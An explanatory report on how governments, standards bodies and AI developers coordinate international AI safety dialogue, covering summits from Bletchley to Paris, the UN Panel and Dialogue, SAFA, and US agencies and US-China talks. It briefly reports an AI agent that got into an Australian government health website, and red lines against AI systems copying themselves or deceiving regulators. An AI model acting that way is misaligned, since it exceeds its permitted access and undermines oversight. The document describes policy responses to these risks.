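# How AI developers and governments coordinate international dialogue on AI safety

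## The parties, what they discuss and how binding their agreements are

In the international dialogue on AI safety, governments, standards bodies and the companies that build advanced AI exchange test methods, warnings, technical standards and commitments. The dialogue is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's Moonshot. No single body is responsible for the whole dialogue. The present arrangements date largely from two summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks, and in Seoul in 2024, developers made joint safety commitments.

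Which AI models count as "frontier" changes over time. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defined the term by capability in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and set no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. A fixed threshold would soon go out of date, but without one the parties have to settle which models and companies each agreement covers.

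AI risks cross borders because AI products are used internationally. A developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download, alter and redistribute them. Failures can also affect other countries, as when an AI agent from OpenAI, an American company, got into an Australian government health website. AI companies also answer to several governments at once. Australia intends to regulate every frontier company that wishes to operate there, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman. On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone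 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

### Three kinds of party

Companies know the most about their models because they hold the training records, internal test results and usage logs. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called them the world's foremost experts on their own products, and added that governments should stay aware of the companies' interests. Companies are also the first to decide whether to train a model, release it, restrict it or shut it down. The World Internet Conference noted that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements whether its safeguards are fully in place. A company can bind itself and, through contracts, its customers and suppliers, but it cannot bind its competitors.

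Standards bodies write agreed technical requirements or methods. Established ones include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO); the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical technology; and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. They know how to define and measure things in a way that specialists from rival firms and countries will accept. They decide what a standard contains, but a company follows it only if it wants to or if a customer or a law requires it. Countries disagree about who should steer the work. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, a report from about 2021, contrasted the industry-led approach of the governments in its forum with China's state-centred one.

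Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their model is FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates itself, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The comparison somewhat overstates the powers SAFA would have, because US securities law backs FINRA's power to fine and expel brokers, whereas an industry body without such a law could discipline only the firms that had agreed to let it.

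Governments can bind companies, but the government offices that understand the models usually lack the power to do so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after a US executive order of June 2026, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical office that tests advanced AI and develops test methods. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, but those agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. Export-control officials in the same department have more power. In June 2026 they temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards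 for Super Intelligence. It had $10 million a year and no permanent head in early November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Asia Society found a similar gap in China, where many ministries and security agencies have a stake in frontier AI but none has a clear mandate to evaluate its risks. Under Australia's plan, a new regulator would enforce the rules and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical knowledge.

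### Four kinds of exchange

A test method is a procedure for finding out what a model can do or how it behaves. Two teams can reach different conclusions about the same model if they give it different tasks, so the parties need to share their tasks and test conditions as well as their scores. For example, government testing offices in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have tested AI agents jointly.

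Information about risks and incidents is more urgent and more sensitive, because a warning loses value quickly and may expose a weakness that others could exploit. In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

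Technical standards put a practice in writing so that others can check whether it is being followed. A standard for technical documentation, for instance, lists the records a developer should keep, so an auditor in another country knows what to ask for. Commitments concern how developers act, as in Paris, where the developers promised to build in mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

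### Official, mixed and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Official talks (track 1) are between government representatives. Mixed talks (track 1.5) include both officials and outside experts. In unofficial talks (track 2), nobody represents a government. China-US Focus defines the last two this way.

The United States and China use all three kinds of dialogue. In their official dialogue, which Bessent says is on "superintelligence", they are meant to share practices for testing models before release. In a mixed round in Beijing on 25 August 2026, Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants including the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). There are more unofficial dialogues. Jay Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 between China and the West. One of them,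 between Brookings and Tsinghua University, has taken up new issues before the two governments had fully formed their positions. Another, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced a statement in Beijing that set "red lines" for AI systems, including copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) treats the statement as a sign that cooperation is possible.

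Official and unofficial talks can also take place at the same time. In May 2024 the American and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva while experts from both countries met separately in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the Thailand meeting as a deeper exchange.

Unofficial talks allow more freedom, but no one present can commit a government. The mix of participants also matters. China-US Focus observed that most participants in track 2 talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: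 nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The evidence is weak, since it comes from thirteen people drawn mostly from one man's contacts, but it fits a reasonable worry that people who reach an unofficial understanding have more confidence in it than the officials who would have to carry it out.

### From declaration to law

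The same promise can be much more binding in one form than in another. One example, which comes up in nearly every discussion, is a developer's duty to let outsiders test its models.

A declaration states the parties' shared aims and creates a political expectation but no legal duty. The developers who signed the Paris Call undertook to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them to judge what is appropriate. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The text also changed after the signing. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments and ten companies. The copy that Government.nl published the next day lists nine of each and adds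 "verification" to the matters that need immediate results.

A voluntary commitment is more specific because a named company promises particular conduct, sometimes by a date. At the end of September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, who called it morally binding. They have promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, an early December report in Czech from iDNES.cz. The dates are useful because anyone can see whether a company has missed one. But the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

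A technical standard can define what the promise means, including who counts as a qualified auditor and what an audit must cover. SAFA's planners want the organization to settle such questions by supporting outside tests before release and accrediting auditors, as 李 reported in September in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The standard would still be voluntary until a contract or law required companies to follow it.

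A court can enforce a contract, but only against those who signed it. A developer that hires an evaluation firm has more bargaining power than the firm, because it can limit the firm's access and do without its evaluations. Governments could use contracts to put pressure on developers by making safety records a condition of public purchases, as the World Internet Conference recommended.

A law binds the companies it covers whether or not they agree. The European Union's AI Act has placed obligations on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On 10 November 2026, the day after the Paris signing, Australia announced a plan to make independent evaluation mandatory for frontier companies, with "significant penalties" for those that refuse. Piper Alderman pointed out that the announcement included no draft bill, start date or threshold for deciding which companies it covers. A treaty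 binds states, and it usually binds companies only after those states pass domestic laws.

These forms depend on one another. The strictest promise in the Paris Call is to comply with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so it requires nothing where a national authority has no such standards.

### Who leads and who is missing

The table shows the usual division of work in early December 2026, but a party with little say in one forum may have more in another.

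| Exchange | Who leads | Who contributes | Who has no seat, or little say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Frontier developers; AI safety institutes | Universities; independent evaluators | Countries without a testing office |
| Risks and incidents | The developer whose system failed; governments on state-to-state channels | Users; other developers; outside researchers | Third countries outside a two-way channel |
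| Technical standards | Standards bodies; SAFA, if it launches | Developers; institutes; specialists | Many countries that use the models but do not build them |
| Commitments about conduct | Governments that convene talks; companies that sign | Research and civil society groups | Standards bodies; the public |

No party leads every row. Developers come closest because they hold the evidence for the first two rows, but they cannot write laws or speak for a state. Standards bodies lead one row but are missing from another, because none appears on either published list of Paris signatories, even though those signatories want common technical standards. There is also a gap between countries. According to an Atlantic Council commentary of July 2026, a handful of countries develop and evaluate the most influential models, while many societies that use them have little influence over the standards.

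Companies don't always take the same position as their home government or as each other. At Seoul in 2024, the Chinese government did not join the statement between governments, but Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, signed the company commitments. The United States was also divided over the Paris Call. Bessent took part in the discussion, but the US government did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not.

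Proposals for a clearer division of responsibility differ on how to divide it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) does so by type of institution, with national governments leading and regulating, international bodies coordinating standards and oversight, and research institutions evaluating independently. The World Internet Conference would divide it according to who controls a model, has the information and can respond. The second approach suits emergencies better, since the party that can switch a system off is often a company, but it also gives much of the responsibility to the party with the most to lose from acting.

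The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing test protocols. Fewer than 30 per cent had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and only about a quarter had clear boundaries of responsibility among the parties. The assessment would miss secret arrangements, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

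The newest arrangements have the same gap. As of September, SAFA's planners had not decided how it would share testing with CAISI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements about the US-China alert channel did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If a developer found that its model had caused harm abroad, its own government's testers would have no power to intervene, the foreign regulator would have no access to the model, and the relevant standard would still be a draft. It is unclear who would act when a matter falls between two remits in this way.

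## International forums and where their mandates overlap

Governments and companies have worked out most of their remits in a handful of international forums that nobody planned as a set. Britain started a series of summits in 2023. That year the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, wrote a code of conduct for developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now collects company reports about the code. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue in 2025. In less than four weeks at the end of 2026, meetings in Paris, Barbados and London each produced another text on AI safety.

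### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit series has no permanent secretariat or founding treaty. Each host government chooses the guests and theme and leads the drafting of a closing statement. Any follow-up depends on the next host and on what the signatories do at home.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain got the United States and China to endorse the same declaration. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, and were most worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The declaration set no specific obligations for any country. The more lasting results were the first AI safety institute, which Britain had announced a week earlier, and the International AI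 Safety Report, a review of the evidence that came out of the summit and was led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Participants accepted that one summit would not be enough, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, at what threshold a risk would become intolerable, and what the company would do as a model approached that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, and about a dozen had published one within a year of the deadline. The quality of a framework is much harder to check, because each company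 sets its own thresholds and nobody has the authority to rule that a company has crossed them.

France renamed its event the AI Action Summit and widened the subject. People from more than 100 countries came to Paris in February 2025, and the closing text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covered only civil uses of AI. China was among the 61 countries that signed, but the United States and Britain refused. They gave opposing reasons. US Vice President J. D. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while a British spokesman complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggested another motive, that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington.

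India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised the preparations around seven themes, one of which was safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, which contained only voluntary initiatives. The United States returned as a signatory because the declaration committed countries to very little. The summit series now includes far more countries than it did at Bletchley, but it spends a smaller share of its time on frontier AI.

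### Company reports through the OECD

Japan began the G7's work on AI, called the Hiroshima process, while chairing the group in 2023. Its code of conduct lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting on their limitations. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. A company answers a standard questionnaire on how it identifies risks, secures its models, handles incidents and governs itself, and the OECD publishes the answers.

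Companies all answer the same questions under the OECD's reporting framework, which makes them easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks do. Reporting is voluntary and the OECD does not audit the answers, so readers need other evidence to verify what a company says about its practices. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so its government did not help write the questions.

### The UN Panel and Dialogue

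The General Assembly created both UN bodies by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathers evidence and stays out of politics. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, IT-Online reported in July 2026. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chair it. In a preliminary report at the start of that month, the members warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities.

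Bengio therefore leads two international reviews of the evidence on AI. Others include a research agenda agreed in Singapore and a planned report from the Global South. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wrote that such efforts had largely been "moving in isolation". Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and helped to lead the safety session at the UN's first Dialogue. She wanted the Dialogue to connect these reviews. She also wanted the institutes' network, in which government testing offices cooperate, to work with the Panel on what to measure and how.

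The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement, and every UN member state may attend. Companies, researchers and civil society groups may also take part but must register for each session, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* cautions against assuming that a place at one session guarantees a place at the next. The Panel must present its findings at each session. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

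The session's co-chairs published a summary in their own names in September. No government signed it, and none has to act on it. The co-chairs reported some convergence but also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) noted. The second session will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job because they must also get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

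Forums within the UN also duplicate one another. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, held its own AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva in July 2025 with 53 other UN entities. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) then offered the results as material for the new Dialogue. A year later, the new Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society all took place in Geneva in the same week.

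### Capacity first or safety first

The co-chairs consulted for six months before the Geneva session and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. There was broad agreement that the process should continue after July, with more than 500 submissions asking for this.

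More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than anyone else, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Many of the people asking for safety were therefore probably from the same regions as the governments asking for capacity, so the figures do not fit well with a split between rich countries that worry about safety and poor ones that want access. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, which makes them a poor guide to world opinion but a better guide to what each group will push for in the discussions.

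The split affects the agenda because only governments negotiate. Civil society groups can outnumber them in submissions but cannot vote, so the official priorities are likely to lean towards capacity. Consistent with this, CADE's list of recurring themes from Geneva includes infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and the gap between countries in access to AI, but not the testing of frontier models. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the session in *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* that existing commitments need financing and measurable progress. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), written before the session, proposed six outcomes to address gaps that member states had named. One was a framework for evaluating frontier AI, and others covered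 subjects such as information integrity and the use of AI in public services.

The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests, because a country cannot take part in safety work without trained people. Amandeep Singh Gill, a UN envoy, said in November 2026 that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to incidents, while low-income countries have six. An international warning system would be of little use to a government with nobody to act on the warning. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has tried to link the two priorities. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he has asked for help so that countries can test AI in local conditions, and he has proposed a global fund for capacity-building.

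A common agenda is therefore possible, but it would probably require wealthier countries to pay for capacity in return for the others' support for common safety rules. Such bargains take time. Governments also risk agreeing only on the easy issues, training and access, and putting off the question of what frontier developers must do.

### Four weeks at the end of 2026

France moved faster by inviting a smaller group. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some of them by video, to follow up on talks between heads of government and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The French presidency described the resulting Paris Call as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Companies signed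 the same text as governments in Paris, whereas at Seoul they had made their commitments in a separate document.

The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository where they would publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Governments agreed to give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns, and accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage across borders. All the signatories committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but left open whether to create a new cooperation mechanism for this.

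None of the promises made in Paris has a deadline like the one set at Seoul, which let outsiders see which companies had fallen behind. The Paris signatories also set no common limit on risk, so a developer could keep every promise and still decide for itself how dangerous a model it would release.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how effective the commitments could be without the two leading AI countries. Support has still grown. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined early, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that he also argued companies should have to accept the principles to gain market access. That would give Google and Meta a much stronger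 reason to sign, but governments would first have to turn a loosely worded declaration into law.

Macron made that argument by video to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted. There Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Accounts of his request differ. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop the framework within a year, while the UN's own news report, which allAfrica carried as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reports that he called on them to "begin discussions". It is realistic for states to start negotiating within a year, but finishing in that time would be very fast for the UN, whose members took about a year to settle the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue.

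The organisers wanted the framework to set out common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. It would not be a treaty. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier AI and shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks. He presented the Panel and the Dialogue as the means of achieving this. However, a Secretary-General can only ask states to do this, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He has said he will recommend the subject to his successor.

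A week after Bridgetown, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. He wants its leaders to agree the compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. He named four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* added that Britain's AI Security Institute would propose international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Few people know what form the compact would take, according to a Politico analysis retold in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One source in the analysis described something close to a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that Britain may settle for an agreement among only some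 G20 members.

The most recent text, the ten Dumfries House Principles of 4 December, came from outside government. King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks among companies, officials and academics, which led to the principles. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop them. The principles describe prudence at the frontier as common sense and call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design".

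The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) that it was up to engineers to put them into practice, for example by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The principles' main value may lie in the conversations that produced them. Google DeepMind and Nvidia took part, although neither Google nor Nvidia is on the published lists for the Paris Call. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies argued about or which proposals they dropped.

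### China's case for the United Nations

China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, and it has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, a few months after the United States sponsored one on safe and trustworthy AI. The Assembly adopted both by consensus.

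China's official position is that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, an expert report whose contributors include several Chinese state bodies and some foreign academics, makes the fullest case for this position. It argues that AI risks cross borders, so no country can contain them through its own rules. It also argues that the present forums are fragmented, and that countries differ widely in their ability to govern AI and in what they want from governance. It objects to export controls as a zero-sum policy that makes countries less willing to cooperate, and concludes that only a system centred on the UN would have enough authority and include everyone.

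The point about inclusion is the most persuasive, since no other forum is open to every country. The point about borders is sound, but it could equally justify a larger institutes' network or a treaty among the countries with frontier developers. The contributors also cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from an OECD monitor that draws on news reports, so some of the increase reflects greater press attention.

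China also has an interest in the choice of forum. American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips, and it has no seat in the G7 or the OECD, but in the General Assembly it can count on support from many developing countries. The same is true of the United States, which has more influence in small groups of allies and told the Security Council in 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. China's proposal for a new organisation is also slightly at odds with its case against fragmentation, because the organisation would be another forum.

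### Duplication, gaps and the choice of venue

The table compares the forums by function, as of 5 December 2026.

| Function | Forums that have taken it on | What none of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the evidence | International AI Safety Report; UN Panel | Compel developers to supply data |
| Collecting company promises | Seoul commitments; Hiroshima code; Paris Call | Rule on whether a company has kept them |
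| Publishing company practices | OECD framework; repository planned under the Paris Call | Audit what companies report |
| Agreeing how to evaluate models | Institutes' network; Paris Call; framework requested by Guterres; planned Manchester Compact | Choose between rival methods |
| Building capacity | UN Dialogue; New Delhi and Bridgetown summits; China's initiatives | Guarantee the money |
| Limiting dangerous development | Seoul commitments, with limits that each company sets | Set a limit for everyone |

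Mandates overlap most on evaluation. Four groups have taken on much the same task, and two of them want to finish in late November 2027. This need not do any harm if they all adopt the methods of the institutes' network, whose role the Paris signatories recognised. If they write separate methods, developers will have to decide which to follow and may well choose the least demanding. By contrast, no forum is responsible for common limits on development.

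With so many venues, governments and companies can choose the ones that suit them. Google and Meta both signed the Seoul commitments, which let each company write its own thresholds, and both stayed out of the Paris Call. Google has not had to explain its absence at length, because it can point to Seoul and to its part in the Dumfries House Principles as evidence of good faith. China's government supported Bletchley, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi, and its largest investment is in the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart during 2026. Governments and companies don't always choose a venue to avoid duties, though. Britain said it rejected the 2025 statement because the text was vague, and it has since joined the Paris Call.

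The choice of venue also affects how demanding a text can be, and no venue has yet produced a demanding text that both the American and Chinese governments accept. Both accepted the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and the resolution that created the UN bodies, but none of these gives developers specific duties. The texts that do, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, lack the Chinese government's support, and the Paris Call also lacks the American government's.

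Some overlap is still useful. When the US and UK rejected the Paris statement in February 2025, the Seoul deadline still applied and companies kept publishing their frameworks. The OECD had opened its reporting framework the same week, and six months later the General Assembly agreed on the Panel and the Dialogue. With only a single global forum, work might have stalled for most of that year. Two scientific reviews can also be checked against each other, and a small group can try out an idea, such as a shared repository of test results, before 193 countries have to agree on it. Burnham made a related point when he said the world could not wait for his own summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

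One forum can back up another, however, only if the two don't fail for the same reason. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. His objection applies to the G20 as much as to the UN, so adding forums does little to make up for US absence. More forums also burden the smallest countries most. The governments that asked for capacity-building in Geneva must now prepare for a UN Dialogue in May 2027 and a UN review in September, and respond to Guterres's request by November, often with the same few officials.

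## Which government offices speak on AI safety abroad

Large governments have enough officials to attend every forum, but those officials come from departments with different powers. In the United States, the technical staff who compare test methods with Britain and Japan do not run the talks with China, and the officials who run those talks do not control which chips Chinese companies may buy. A foreign government or company therefore has to work out which office can deliver what it wants.

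### Testing and security in the United States

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of the American government's technical work with other countries on frontier AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI also represents the United States in the institutes' network, whose other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

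CAISI can offer these partners staff time, test methods and joint exercises, but it cannot promise them access to American companies' models because the companies work with CAISI voluntarily. China does not belong to the network, and NIST lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of CAISI's work in the network.

President Trump gave the more sensitive testing to other agencies in an executive order of 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order gave three bodies 60 days to design the arrangement: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, according to Mondaq's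 *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, therefore had only an advisory role in designing the main American scheme for testing models before release.

The scheme covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies measure those capabilities against a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but pointed out that a developer's own staff may not learn the results if they lack security clearance. She also argued that the secrecy would undermine trust both at home and abroad. A foreign institute that has tested the same model cannot check its result against the NSA's. The NSA could tell close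 allies more, since the United States already exchanges intelligence with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. But the information would go to their intelligence agencies, which might not be allowed to share it with a testing office.

Government agencies also help developers choose which partners get a model early, and the order sets no criteria for choosing them. A foreign bank or software company that wanted early access might have to satisfy both the developer and the US government. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He had some grounds for concern, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from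 using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

### The Treasury's talks and the Commerce Department's controls

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China, which grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, he and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and China's top trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in New York. The two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue, and Bessent proposed that they notify each other of incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as part of the existing economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

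Bessent can offer China further meetings, a point of contact and, if Trump agrees, a joint political commitment. But he has had to leave out American export controls, which are probably the subject China cares about most. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported that Greer said the controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion.

The Commerce Department administers those controls. On 16 November, days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over chips but played them down after the summit and said all the officials were committed to following Trump's instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI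 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the new restrictions, so Bessent's department was negotiating with China while helping to limit its access to chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the administration for the restrictions. She advised China to negotiate with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. Other governments could do the same, which would make it harder for the United States to keep to one position.

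### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump used his social media platform to announce the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. He had issued two related executive orders on 29 September, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the SI Force as a separate, later step. Its legal basis appears to be the president's general authority to direct his own officials. He can organise their work without a new law, but he cannot give them new powers over companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump has not said what powers the task force will have. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the task force has no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

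Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the SI Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vice President J. D. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and two people from outside government, the former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, also take part. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Bessent, who heads the China talks, as a member, but neither the chair nor any vice chair comes from the Commerce Department, which is responsible for both CAISI and export controls.

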